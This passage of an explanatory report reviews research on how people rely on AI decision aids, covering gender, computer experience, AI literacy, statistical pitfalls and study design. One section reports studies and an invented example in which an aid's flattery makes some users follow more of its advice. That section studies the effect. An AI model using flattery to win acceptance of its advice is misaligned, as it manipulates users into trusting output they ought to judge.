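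Comparing averages can also miss gender differences in adoption. *Educational gaps and factors associated with artificial intelligence adoption among Egyptian periodontists* surveyed 275 gum specialists, 150 of them women. Women were more likely than men to be high users of AI (37.3% against 25.6%) and also more likely to be low users (22.0% against 9.6%). If low, moderate and high use score 0, 1 and 2, men average 1.16 and women 1.15. Yet an organisation planning training for the low users would find that most of them were women.

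### Asking for advice

Adoption surveys record whether people use a system, but not when they turn to it during a task. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) measured this directly in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. In their first study, 200 people each planned four events, such as a camping trip and an office recruitment day. For each event they could press a button to see advice from ChatGPT, and they did 81% of the time.

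Men were slightly less likely than women to ask for the aid's help (coefficient = −0.09, *p* = .045). If the request rate was on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference is about 9 percentage points, or roughly one fewer request for every three men over four events.

Confidence was much more clearly related to how often people asked. People who were more confident in their own planning asked less often, and people who were more confident in the AI asked more often. If the men in the sample were more confident planners on average, that alone could have produced the gender difference. In that case, an employer would learn more by surveying staff about their confidence than by recording their gender.

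Even if the difference is real, its consequences would be small. In their second study, Colombatto and colleagues deleted some important steps from advice, then randomly assigned 300 people to receive it or not. People who received the advice included 17.9% of the deleted steps in their plans, while those who didn't receive it included 24.7%. A group that saw the advice 9 percentage points more often would therefore miss only about 0.6 percentage points more of the deleted steps. It would also benefit from the advice, since people who received it wrote more complete plans overall.

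### Following advice

Colombatto and colleagues found no relationship between gender and how closely people's plans followed the advice they had asked for. They measured closeness as the similarity between the two texts. Like weight of advice, this score does not show whether relying on the advice was appropriate.

Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring over-reliance in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*. They gave 210 people from different backgrounds a diagnostic task in wound care, with recommendations from an AI system, and measured how often participants agreed with its wrong recommendations. Women agreed with them significantly less often than men. Physicians, people with certified wound-care training and people who were better at the diagnoses also agreed with them significantly less often than other participants. People who saw more benefit in the system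 agreed with its errors more often.

This is the most relevant finding for someone choosing or training overseers, but it has two possible explanations. Women may have been better at spotting wrong advice, or they may have been less willing to accept any advice, like User C in the earlier example. The false agreement rate alone cannot distinguish the two. It also includes mistakes that participants would have made without the system, although this regression can account for some of them because it includes diagnostic performance.

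### Whether the findings survive correction for multiple tests

A result with *p* = .045 is much less convincing if the researchers tried several tests than if they planned only one. By convention, researchers call a result significant when a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance alone. If they test six characteristics that have no effect, the chance that at least one will appear significant is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, assuming the tests are independent.

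The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With six tests, a result must have a *p*-value below .0083 to count as significant. Applying this to the gender findings gives the following:

| Finding | *p*-value | Number of tests | Corrected threshold | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women trusted the security robot more (Gallimore and colleagues) | .021 | 4 | .0125 | No |
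| Men asked for AI advice less often (Colombatto and colleagues) | .045 | 6 | .0083 | No |
| Women agreed less with wrong wound-care advice (Kücking and colleagues) | Below .05 | At least 5 | .01 at most | Unclear |

The four tests in the robot study cover trust and the three ratings of trustworthiness, and the *p*-value is calculated from the reported test statistic (*z* = −2.30). The six tests in the advice study compare the rate of requests with gender, age, education level, field of study, employment sector and employment status. Colombatto and colleagues also compared these six characteristics with reliance on the advice, and counting those tests would bring the total to twelve and the threshold to .0042. Kücking and colleagues name five significant predictors, and any others they tested would lower the threshold further. Their abstract calls the gender effect significant but does not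 give its exact *p*-value.

The Bonferroni correction is strict, and researchers must use judgement in choosing which tests to count. Gallimore and colleagues had predicted that women would trust the robot more, so a reader who treats that prediction as the study's one main question could reasonably accept the uncorrected result. This is harder to justify in the advice study, where the gender comparison was one of several secondary analyses of user characteristics.

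A difference that fails the correction may still be real, but the study provides too little evidence to separate it from chance, so researchers should test it again with new participants. Even if the true difference were as large as the one observed at *p* = .045, a repeat with the same number of people would have only about a 50% chance of reaching significance.

### How an aid's voice or manner can produce a gender difference

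Two careful studies can reach different conclusions about gender if they use different aids. Lee tested this possibility in *Flattery may get computers somewhere, sometimes* (2008), an experiment in which computers presented as male or female advised women and men. According to the summary by Gallimore and colleagues, flattery influenced women more than men. Participants also complied more with the computers presented as male.

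An invented example shows what this can do to a comparison. Suppose that women and men use two versions of the same aid, one of which compliments them on their questions before it gives its advice:

| Share of advice followed | Plain version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 60% |
| Men | 50% | 52% |

A researcher who tests only the plain version will find no gender difference, while one who tests only the flattering version will find that women follow 8 percentage points more of the advice than men do. If half the participants get each version and the researcher reports only the average, the difference will be 4 points, which is wrong for both versions. Gender and the aid's manner interact statistically, so the effect of one depends on the other.

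The security robot had a male voice, so we cannot separate women's trust in robots from their response to that voice. The voice could have raised or lowered their trust. Gallimore and colleagues cite one study in which people rated a robot of the opposite gender as more credible and trustworthy, and another in which people reacted more negatively to a robot adviser of the opposite gender. Repeating the study with a female voice in the video would show whether the voice mattered.

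The task can have a similar effect. In a study by Mutlu and colleagues, also cited there, participants played a video game with Honda's robot Asimo. Men liked the robot less when competing against it than when cooperating with it, while women's ratings did not change.

A gender difference found with one aid may not apply to another, or to the same aid after an update changes its voice or tone. If an aid's flattery causes some users to accept bad advice, removing the flattery would address the problem more directly than giving those users extra training.

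### What a difference of 0.2 standard deviations means

Suppose women and men differ in reliance by 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a small effect. Three calculations show what this difference means in practice, assuming that scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. Here *d* is the difference between the group means, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

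- Overlap between the two distributions = 2Φ(−*d*/2) = 2Φ(−0.1) ≈ 92%
- Chance that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower group = Φ(*d*/√2) = Φ(0.141) ≈ 56%
- People needed in each group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*² ≈ 390

The last formula gives the sample size for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. The figure 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the 80%. Larger differences are easier to detect, but the groups still overlap heavily:

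| Difference | Overlap | Chance that the member of the higher group scores higher | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 92% | 56% | about 390 |
| 0.35 standard deviations | 86% | 60% | about 130 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 80% | 64% | about 63 |

If women and men differed in reliance by 0.2 standard deviations, a manager who chose between one woman and one man by gender would be right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Gender would explain about 1% of the variation in reliance, so it would be a poor way to predict what one person will do. Discrimination law may also restrict such a choice.

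A small average difference can still matter across a large population. If a bank's chatbot has a million users, a slightly higher rate of over-reliance in one group could harm thousands more people in that group. The bank would have reason to investigate the cause, but it could not tell from a customer's gender whether that customer would follow bad advice.

The experiments above had too few participants to detect differences of this size reliably. In a simple comparison of two groups, the robot study and the first advice study (100 women and 94 men) each had about a 28% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and the study of 114 students had about a 19% chance. Their null results are therefore weak evidence that women and men are alike.

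Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 126 men and 74 women in the robot study, an observed difference had to be at least about 0.29 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true difference were 0.2, every significant result from a study of this size would overstate it. The observed 0.35 may be accurate, or chance may have enlarged a smaller difference.

Even 390 people per group may be too few, because reliance scores based on only 20 pieces of wrong advice are imprecise. If 40% of the variation in scores is noise rather than stable differences between people, the required sample rises to about 650 per group.

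### Designing a better test

An evaluator first has to decide what the test is for, because tests for different purposes can give different answers. A consumer agency that wants to know whether women and men experience different rates of harm, whatever the reason, should report the overall difference. A hospital deciding whom to train needs to know whether gender still predicts reliance after accounting for staff experience and expertise.

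Suppose that nurses in a hospital follow 40% of wrong advice and physicians follow 20%, with no difference between women and men in either job. Of 100 women on the staff, 80 are nurses and 20 are physicians. Of 100 men, 40 are nurses and 60 are physicians.

| | Nurses | Physicians | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80 | 20 | 36% |
| Men | 40 | 60 | 28% |

Women on this staff follow wrong advice 8 percentage points more often than men, but only because a larger share of them are nurses. A comparison within each job would show no difference. Conversely, a difference within each job may disappear from the overall figures if one gender is concentrated in the job with less over-reliance.

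The evaluator should therefore record at least three other characteristics: computer experience, expertise at the task without the aid, and occupation. These should be measured before participants use the aid, because using it can change how people describe their experience and skill. The evaluator can then compare how well these characteristics predict reliance with and without gender. If adding gender barely improves predictions for people outside the original analysis, the hospital has no practical use for gender as a predictor.

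Adjustment works only if the sample contains enough women and men in each job. If experience is measured crudely, some of its effect will remain in the gender difference. Adjustment hardly changed the adoption gap in the European survey, so an evaluator cannot assume that the other characteristics will explain a gender difference.

The evaluator should also count reliance on right advice as well as wrong advice, which would resolve the uncertainty in the wound-care result.

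To find out whether flattery increases reliance more among women than among men, a researcher needs to test whether the two effects differ from each other. A significant effect among women but not among men is not enough, because the effects could be 6 and 5 percentage points, with only the first just reaching significance. Detecting a gender difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 780 people in total. Detecting an interaction, in this case a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the effects on women and men, takes about 3,100, divided equally among women and men with each version of the aid. Most organisations should therefore test only one or two interactions that they have good reason to expect, such as between gender and the voice of the aid they plan to use.

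Before collecting data, the evaluator should write down and date a plan that specifies:

1. The main outcome and the formula for calculating it.
2. The characteristics for which the analysis will adjust.
3. The interactions it will test.
4. The number of tests and how it will correct for them.
5. The rules for excluding participants.
6. The smallest difference that would affect a decision.

If an analysis plan registered in advance covers the gender analysis, it prevents an evaluator from trying several definitions of over-reliance and reporting the one that produces a gender difference. Colombatto and colleagues registered their experiments in advance, but they describe their demographic analyses as secondary.

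The last item in the plan makes a null result useful. Suppose a hospital decides to change its training only if the difference is at least 0.3 standard deviations. With 390 women and 390 men, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 either side of the estimate. If the observed difference is 0.05, the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.19. The hospital can conclude that any difference is too small to justify changing its training, which is a stronger conclusion than "not significant".

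The evaluator must also decide how to record gender. Most studies use two categories, which OpenAI inferred from names for its usage figures, excluding everyone else. Colombatto and colleagues gave participants more options, but only five of the 200 people in their first study and one of the 300 in their second identified as non-binary or gender-diverse. These groups are too small to support an estimate, so the findings on aid use apply to women and men, and non-binary people's reliance on aids remains almost unstudied. An evaluator can let people describe their own gender, report how many gave each answer, and publish the anonymised data so that others can combine small groups across studies.

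## Assessing prior experience with computers and AI

Someone who has used computers every day for thirty years may never have tried an AI assistant, and a student who uses one daily may not know how it produces its answers. If researchers class both as "experienced", their results will be hard to interpret. An evaluator has to decide which kind of experience to measure before using it to predict reliance or to adjust a gender comparison.

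### What researchers have counted as experience

Researchers have used "computer experience" to mean at least four things:

| Kind of experience | Usual measure | How the measure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Years, hours or sessions | Treats years of one narrow task like years of varied work |
| Familiarity with the particular aid | Logged interactions, or questions about comfort with it | Recent logs miss earlier use |
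| Computer self-efficacy | Ratings of one's confidence in using computers | Confidence may not match skill |
| AI literacy | A knowledge test or a self-rating | People rate themselves against different standards |

Years of use are easy to record but are a crude measure of experience. Williams (2020), in *The Role of Complexity Within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance*, cites research on work experience that found that the number of times people had performed a task was more closely related to their performance than their time in the job was. A study of US Air Force trainees distinguished between how many different tasks people had done, how often they had repeated each one and how difficult the tasks were. Computer use varies in the same ways. Of two people with five years' experience, one may have spent them answering email and the other building spreadsheets.

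Questionnaires meant to measure familiarity with an aid can measure something else, such as comfort. According to Williams, the familiarity questions in a 2005 experiment by Hampton effectively measured how comfortable people were with the aid's interface. Comfort can differ from familiarity, since a newcomer may find a well-designed interface comfortable on the first day and a clerk may dislike software they know thoroughly.

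Computer self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can use computers successfully. A questionnaire might ask how confident they are that they could finish a job in unfamiliar software with only the manual to help. This differs from confidence in doing the job itself. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes research by Chong and colleagues in which low self-confidence made people more willing to rely on AI, while high self-confidence could lead them to reject its input unfairly. Confidence with computers could plausibly have the opposite effect and make people more willing to use an aid. If a questionnaire mixes the two kinds of confidence, their effects may therefore cancel out and go undetected.

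AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and where they fail. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, point out that existing measures tend to assess whether people believe they know a lot about technology, which is closer to self-efficacy. They wrote a 25-item test of actual knowledge and used Claude and ChatGPT to develop a second, 17-item test, so that their findings would not depend on one set of questions. Even a good general test has limits, because a nurse can know how developers train a language model without knowing which drug interactions a prescribing aid misses.

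Researchers who use self-ratings can also miss a real relationship. Suppose self-rated literacy correlates .3 with tested literacy, and tested literacy correlates −.3 with over-reliance. If self-ratings predict over-reliance only because they partly reflect knowledge, their correlation with over-reliance will be just −.09. A researcher would need about 85 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the relationship with the test, but about 970 with self-ratings. A small study that finds no effect of self-rated literacy therefore provides little evidence about the effect of knowledge.

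### How experience can raise or lower reliance

Practice makes an aid easier to use. People tend to use a decision aid when it reduces the mental effort of reaching a decision, which researchers call cognitive cost. Someone who no longer has to think about which button to press may therefore use the aid more often. They may also have more attention left to judge its recommendations, so easier use does not necessarily lead to over-reliance.

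Experience can also teach people where an aid fails. Williams cites an experiment with 135 people by Kaplan and Reneau, in which participants relied less on an aid when they knew beforehand how well it predicted. In a later experiment with 91 people, participants were more likely to rely on an aid when the researchers did not disclose its predictive ability. These results concern reliance in general, so people who knew how well the aid predicted may have rejected some correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

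People can learn from an aid's mistakes only if they find out about them. A writer sees immediately when a spell-checker replaces a correct name. A bank employee who accepts a forecast that a client has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year may wait a year for the outcome, and even a default would not prove the forecast wrong. Someone could use such an aid for ten years and learn how to operate it without learning much about its errors.

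Williams suggests that reliance on a familiar system can also become routine. After hundreds of correct outputs, checking the next one may seem pointless. A very accurate aid gives its users few mistakes to learn from. If it is right 99% of the time, someone who carefully checks 100 outputs will find about one error.

One person can both learn an aid's weaknesses and become careless about the rest of its output. A clerk may know that address software often mishandles flat numbers, check every flat number and accept everything else unread. The clerk might follow as much wrong advice overall as a new colleague does, but in different cases. To detect this, a test should include both well-known and unfamiliar kinds of error.

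### The Theory of Technology Dominance

In 1998, Arnold and Sutton proposed the Theory of Technology Dominance to explain when people rely on a decision aid. In this theory, reliance means accepting the aid's recommendation, whether or not it is right. The theory predicts reliance from four factors:

- Task experience: how much experience the person has of the task, and how far they have developed their own strategies for it.
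- Task complexity: how demanding the decision is.
- Familiarity: how well the person knows the aid.
- Cognitive fit: how well the aid matches the way the person thinks about the problem.

Task experience is the main factor in whether people rely on an aid. A person with little experience gains nothing by rejecting a recommendation, because they have no better method of their own. An experienced person has their own method and will rely on the aid only if this takes less effort than deciding alone. According to the theory, it takes less effort when the task is complex, the person knows the aid well and the aid fits the way they think.

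| Task experience | Complexity, familiarity and fit | Predicted reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Any level | High |
| High | All high | High |
| High | Not all high | Low |

A trainee loan officer would thus tend to accept a computer's credit rating, even on the first day. A veteran might ignore the rating for a simple company, but would accept it for a complicated one if they knew the software and it assessed the accounts much as they would.

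The theory therefore predicts that familiarity affects reliance mainly among experienced people, and only in combination with the other factors. A study that averages the effect over novices and experienced people could find no effect even if the theory is correct.

Earlier experiments had partly supported the theory. Jensen and colleagues tested an aid for judging whether people were telling the truth and found that students relied on it more than police officers did. Hampton also found that less experienced people relied more on an aid, but found no significant effect of familiarity.

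In an experiment, Mackay and colleagues compared people who knew the spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 but not the task with people who knew the task but not the program. Participants' comments suggested that unfamiliar software kept task experts from applying what they knew. But only 18 people took part, and the two groups differed in both kinds of experience.

### Testing the theory with a financial company's records

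Williams tested the theory on real decisions at a large multinational financial services company, where employees used a decision aid to rate clients' credit risk. The aid selected one of its built-in statistical models, predicted the client's probability of default over the next 12 months and converted it into a rating on a 27-point scale. The employee could accept the rating or start a process to override it.

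The records covered June to August 2019 and contained 129,614 ratings. Williams excluded 100,619 because the system had generated them without a user's decision or because staff had used an authorised workaround to rate the client without the aid. Williams then randomly selected 250 of the more than 1,300 users. These 250 had made 4,940 decisions and had overridden the aid's rating in 512 of them (10.4%).

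| Factor | How Williams measured it | Coefficient | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task experience | Job title, in five ranks | 0.369 | Yes |
| Familiarity | Number of interactions with the aid during the period | 0.006 | No |
| Cognitive fit | Days on which the employee used the same built-in model | 0.006 | No |

The coefficient for task experience is positive, so senior staff accepted more ratings than junior staff, whereas the theory would usually lead us to expect fewer. Each step up the hierarchy multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.45. Because nearly everyone accepted most ratings, this was a small change in probability. In a fuller analysis, one step in rank raised the probability of acceptance by about 0.9 percentage points for a model of average complexity.

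In the abstract, Williams presents the results as further support for the theory, but acknowledges in the results chapter that the finding on task experience is inconsistent with it. The support comes mainly from a factor Williams added, the complexity of the aid's built-in models. Employees were less likely to accept ratings from more complex models.

The data do not clearly refute the theory either, because Williams did not test its central prediction, that experienced staff rely on the aid most when decision complexity, familiarity and fit are all high. Testing this would require measuring the complexity of each decision. Williams instead estimated separate effects for experience, familiarity and fit, and tested whether the complexity of the model changed each one.

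The measures also differ from the concepts in the theory. Someone who had used the aid for ten years but rated only 20 clients that summer counted as less familiar with it than a newcomer who rated 100. Days of use are weak evidence of whether an aid matches a person's way of thinking. Job title may reflect authority or age as much as experience in rating credit, and staff of different ranks used models of different complexity.

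Excluding the workarounds also removed some of the strongest cases of under-reliance. If an employee distrusted the aid enough to avoid it for some decisions, those decisions would be missing from the data, and the employee might appear to accept nearly all of its ratings. If senior staff found it easier to use the workaround, this alone could make them seem more reliant.

In a follow-up model, the coefficient for task experience was 0.259 and no longer significant (*p* = .11). The software could not fit this model properly, so the result is only weak evidence against the original finding, but it is another reason not to base a policy on job titles. The records also do not show which ratings were right, so junior staff may have overridden more of the aid's mistakes or more of its good ratings.

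### Reliance and background knowledge of AI

Reliance on AI may rise and then fall as people gain experience with it. Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who know nothing about AI will be wary of it, people who know a little will rely on it too much, and people who know a lot will rely on it about as much as they should. They drew on research by Sanchez and Dunning on the "beginner's bubble", in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. Someone who has used a chatbot a few times may think they understand AI without having seen enough of its failures.

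To test this, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the UK and the US. The samples represented all adults, except in China and Russia, where they represented urban adults. Participants had to identify aircraft and could get advice from a human or an AI decision aid, which the researchers described as either more or less competent. Horowitz and Kahn registered the experiment in advance and published it in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

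The results broadly followed the predicted curve. People with the least background in AI were slightly more likely to be averse to it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little background and levelled off at the highest levels. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the aid's described competence also affected the results.

A study that looks only for a straight-line relationship can miss such a curve. Suppose that people with no background in AI follow 20% of wrong advice, people with a little follow 35% and people with a lot follow 25%. If the groups are equally large, a fitted straight line rises by only 2.5 percentage points per level, although the first two groups differ by 15 points. A researcher who compares only the first two groups will conclude that experience increases over-reliance, and one who compares only the last two will conclude the opposite. Evaluators therefore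 need to distinguish at least three levels of experience, rather than just ask whether people have used AI before.

Horowitz and Kahn's measure of background combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. An employer cannot tell from the overall curve which of these matters, and so cannot use it to choose between offering a course and offering more practice. The study also compared different people at one time. People who already have a little knowledge may have sought out AI because they liked it, so someone who moves from no knowledge to a little may not become as reliant as they are.

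### Why people who know less about AI may want to use it more

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. When Tully and colleagues asked four groups to predict the relationship, 64% to 74% of each group gave this answer. All 36 senior executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers with higher AI literacy.

The researchers found the opposite in most of their studies. In a comparison of 27 countries, people in countries with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI. Undergraduates with lower scores on an AI literacy test were more willing to use AI for their assignments, and in another study people with lower scores reported using it more over the previous six months. The country comparison is weak evidence about individuals because countries differ in many other ways, but the later studies tested people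 directly.

Tully and colleagues attribute the greater willingness of people with lower AI literacy to use AI to a sense of magic. They give the example of a system that predicts how funny a joke is. Someone who knows little about AI may imagine that the system has a sense of humour and feel awe, which makes them want to use it, whereas someone who knows more can see that it matches patterns in data. People with higher literacy rated AI as more capable and more ethical and feared it less, so a low opinion of AI does not explain their reluctance to use it.

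If this explanation is right, the effect should depend on the task. In their last study, Tully and colleagues varied whether the tasks seemed to require distinctly human qualities. People with lower literacy were more receptive to AI than people with higher literacy when the tasks seemed to require these qualities, but this difference reversed for the other tasks.

The type of task helps to reconcile Tully and colleagues' findings with those of Horowitz and Kahn, who found slight aversion among the people with the least background. Identifying an aircraft does not seem to need a sense of humour or an emotional life, so Tully and colleagues' results would also lead us to expect less enthusiasm for this use of AI among people who know little about it. The same people might be wary of an AI system that labels aircraft but keen on one that writes wedding speeches.

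The two studies also measured different outcomes and predictors. Tully and colleagues measured whether people wanted to use AI or had used it, whereas Horowitz and Kahn examined how advice affected people's decisions during a task. A person can be eager to try an AI assistant and still check its answers. Tully and colleagues tested only knowledge, so someone who had used AI a great deal without learning how it works could score low on their measure of literacy but fairly high on Horowitz and Kahn's measure of background.

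Because people with low AI literacy are more receptive to AI, the first volunteers for an organisation's optional aid may include many who know little about how it works. Tully and colleagues warn that demystifying AI could reduce its appeal, so a training course could lower use of the aid. The organisation would have to measure how often people follow the aid's advice when it is right and when it is wrong to know whether the lower use was a loss.

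### Awareness of AI's limits in a writing task

How often people use AI and how well they know its limits can relate differently to their reliance on it. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) asked 149 people in India and the United States to write two short texts each, on topics such as a favourite food or a request for leave. As they typed, an AI system suggested up to ten words at a time, which they could accept with the Tab key. The researchers measured reliance as the proportion of the final text that came from the AI.

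Three of the four groups, 109 people in total, also saw a chart of values that the researchers attributed to the AI system. Among these participants, greater awareness of AI's limitations was associated with a lower proportion of AI text, by an average of 4.9 percentage points for each additional point on a seven-point scale. How often people used AI had no significant relationship with the proportion of AI text (coefficient = 0.027).

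The result is suggestive at best. Gao and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. It tested four predictors against three outcomes, and the reported coefficient and standard error imply a *p*-value of about .01, which misses the Bonferroni threshold of .0042 for twelve tests. Participants rated their own literacy after the writing tasks, in a survey with only four questions covering three aspects of literacy.

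Country could also explain the relationship, because the regression did not include it as a predictor. Indian participants took 44% of their text from the AI system, compared with 18% for Americans. If Americans also rated themselves as more aware of AI's limits, some of the difference between countries could have appeared in the regression as an effect of awareness.

This study also has no right or wrong answers against which to judge reliance. A person who accepts a harmless phrase in a request for leave relies on the aid without over-relying on it. The finding suggests that people who are aware of AI's limits write more of their own text, but it doesn't show that they are better at spotting bad suggestions.

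### Who checks a chatbot's answers

An experiment in which a chatbot gave some wrong answers comes closer to testing that ability. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot suggested an answer to each question and was right on three of the six. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source.

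Earlier studies asked people whether they consulted other sources. Yazan and colleagues considered these self-reports unreliable, so they used a browser extension to record the pages that participants opened. The extension showed participants what it was tracking, so some may have checked other sources more than they would at home.

Most participants were consistent in whether they checked the chatbot's answers. Eighty-two visited a website other than an AI tool on all six questions, 63 never did, and 54 did so on only some questions. Whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether people checked.

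Trust in chatbots strongly predicted whether participants checked other sites, with more trusting participants less likely to do so. Self-rated chatbot literacy did not significantly predict checking. But when the chatbot was wrong, participants who rated their literacy one standard deviation higher had about 50% higher odds of choosing the right answer.

However, more literate participants were not significantly less likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers (coefficient = −0.15, *p* = .37). Each question had four options, so participants who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one. Literacy may have helped them find the right answer after rejecting the chatbot's.

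Checking ordinary websites did not predict accuracy either. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or mislead, so a conscientious participant could check a page and find the chatbot's mistake repeated there. An employer who monitors only whether staff open another source would therefore not learn which of them catch errors.

The study also illustrates how frequent use can have effects that cancel out. People who used chatbots more often rated their literacy higher (*r* = .41) but also trusted chatbots more (*r* = .33). When the chatbot was wrong, literacy went with higher accuracy and trust with lower accuracy. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of how a one-standard-deviation increase in use would affect the odds of a right answer:

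- Through literacy: multiplied by about 1.18
- Through trust: multiplied by about 0.88
- Through both: multiplied by about 1.05

Frequent users would therefore be almost as accurate as infrequent users, although the two groups differ in literacy and trust, which both affect accuracy. The estimate assumes that use causes these differences, but the study did not test this. Yazan and colleagues also left frequency of use out of their models because it overlapped with literacy and trust.

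The direction of the relationship with trust is also uncertain, because participants rated their trust and literacy after the task. Someone who checked the chatbot's answers and found mistakes may have reported less trust as a result. In Hass's experiment with skin photographs, trust was much more closely related to behaviour when students rated it after the task.

### Why usage logs do not show that experience changed people

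Usage logs avoid many problems with self-report, and a company can use them to compare new users with people who have used a tool for months. But people who disliked the tool, distrusted it or had no use for it may have left before they could be counted as experienced, so the two groups could differ even if experience had no effect.

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software. Users can approve each step or let the agent act automatically. Suppose 100 people start using one. Half are cautious and let it act automatically in 10% of their sessions, and the other half do so in 50%. Reviewing every step is tedious, so more of the cautious users stop using the agent.

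| | Cautious users (10% automatic) | Other users (50% automatic) | Average rate of automatic approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 50 | 50 | 30% |
| Sixth month | 15 | 45 | 40% |

Automatic approval rises from 30% to 40% in the logs because the people who left had a lower average, not because anyone became less careful with experience. The company could discover this by checking the first-month records of the 60 people who stayed, whose average was already 40%.

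Even a change within the same people may have another cause, such as improvements to the agent between the first month and the sixth, or users giving it easier jobs. Automatic approval is an incomplete measure of supervision. Someone who lets the agent run but watches it and interrupts when it goes wrong may supervise it more closely than someone who approves each step without reading it, so the company should record interruptions as well as approvals.

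The financial company's records have a similar problem. Senior staff are the people who stayed and were promoted, and employees who often disagreed with the aid may have moved to other work. The higher acceptance rate among senior staff could therefore reflect who stayed rather than what they learned on the job.

An employer can test the effect of experience more directly by introducing an aid in stages. It could randomly choose half of the staff to receive the aid in January and give it to the rest in April. In April, before the second group has used the aid in its work, both groups would use the same version of it to judge the same cases, including some with seeded errors. The first group must include everyone who received the aid in January, even those who stopped using it. Any difference beyond chance would then show the effect of three months' access to the aid.

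## Separating computer experience from skill at the task

The senior staff in the credit-rating records may have known more about credit than their junior colleagues, but they may also have spent longer using the company's software. Task expertise and computer experience often grow together, although they could affect reliance in quite different ways.

Task expertise gives people an independent way to judge an aid's output. A radiologist who recognises a shadow on an X-ray as a rib can reject an aid's suggestion that it is a tumour. The same expertise can also make the radiologist overconfident and so more likely to reject correct suggestions. Computer experience may have neither effect. Someone who has used computers for decades but never studied X-rays cannot tell a rib from a tumour, so they have no opinion of their own to favour over the aid's. AI literacy is separate from both task expertise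 and computer experience.

In the mammogram and wound-care studies, more skilled participants were better at resisting wrong advice, but the results do not show whether these participants also rejected more of the correct advice.

### Why performance with an algorithm might rise and then fall

Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, argue that task experience makes people better at telling when an algorithm is wrong but also more averse to taking its advice. This ability grows quickly at first and then levels off, while aversion is strongest among experts.

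If *x* is a person's task experience, the argument can be written as

*G*(*x*) = *A*(*x*) − *R*(*x*),

where *G* is how much better the person performs with the algorithm than alone, *A* is the gain from being able to judge its advice and *R* is the loss from rejecting good advice. *G* rises while *A* grows faster than *R*, peaks when they grow at the same rate, and then falls. People with a moderate amount of experience should therefore gain most from the algorithm. They will not necessarily perform best, because an expert may gain nothing from the algorithm and still outperform everyone else.

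The case for growing aversion comes partly from a study by Logg, Minson and Moore, which Allen and Choudhury cite. National security professionals heavily discounted advice from both people and algorithms, and this made their forecasts worse. Experts know the reasons for their own opinions but often cannot see the reasons for the algorithm's advice. They may also believe, sometimes wrongly, that they have information the algorithm does not take into account.

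The predicted fall in the algorithm's benefit depends on aversion continuing to grow after ability has levelled off. If both level off, the benefit will stop rising but will not fall. Allen and Choudhury accept that the curve will vary between workplaces. They expect it to be flatter where staff can inspect the algorithm's reasoning or control what it does, and to fall more steeply where experts feel that the algorithm threatens their livelihood.

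### An experiment with IT support staff

Allen and Choudhury tested their argument at a large Indian technology company, where support staff resolve technical problems that other employees report in "help tickets". The company had more than 7,000 sets of repair instructions, and finding the right one could take half an hour. Its engineers built a tool that matched the text of a ticket to the most likely instructions and carried out whichever set the worker chose. The worker still had to check details such as the server address. The tool's first suggestion was right for about 90% of tickets, but nobody told the staff this.

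The 153 participants had up to 15 years' experience in IT, with an average of six. Each had four hours to resolve four tickets by hand and four with the tool. Most received the same four problems for both methods, with small changes such as a different user ID. The company randomised which method came first.

The tool made little difference on average. Staff resolved 70% of tickets with it and 68% by hand. But the effect varied greatly with experience:

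| Years in IT | Effect of the tool, all tickets | Effect of the tool, first-time tickets only |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | −21.2 points | −29.4 points |
| 4–6 | +16.2 points | −0.6 points |
| 7–9 | +19.8 points | +21.1 points |
| 10 or more | −5.1 points | +4.8 points |

The last column leaves out tickets that a worker had already seen in the other format. The loss among the newest staff and the gain among those with seven to nine years' experience were statistically significant in both analyses. The gain among staff with four to six years' experience disappeared in the second analysis, which had only 182 tickets for this group. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +18 points, so the tool could have helped or harmed them. Neither effect was significant for the most experienced staff. The results support a benefit that rises and then falls with experience, but they leave some doubt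 about how much experience staff need before the tool helps them.

Staff accepted 63% of the tool's wrong first suggestions and rejected 16% of its right ones, according to calculations from the published averages. Because the tool was usually right, staff rejected right suggestions on more tickets (14.2%) than they accepted wrong ones (6.2%). When staff rejected a right suggestion, they usually handed the ticket back to be resolved by hand later.

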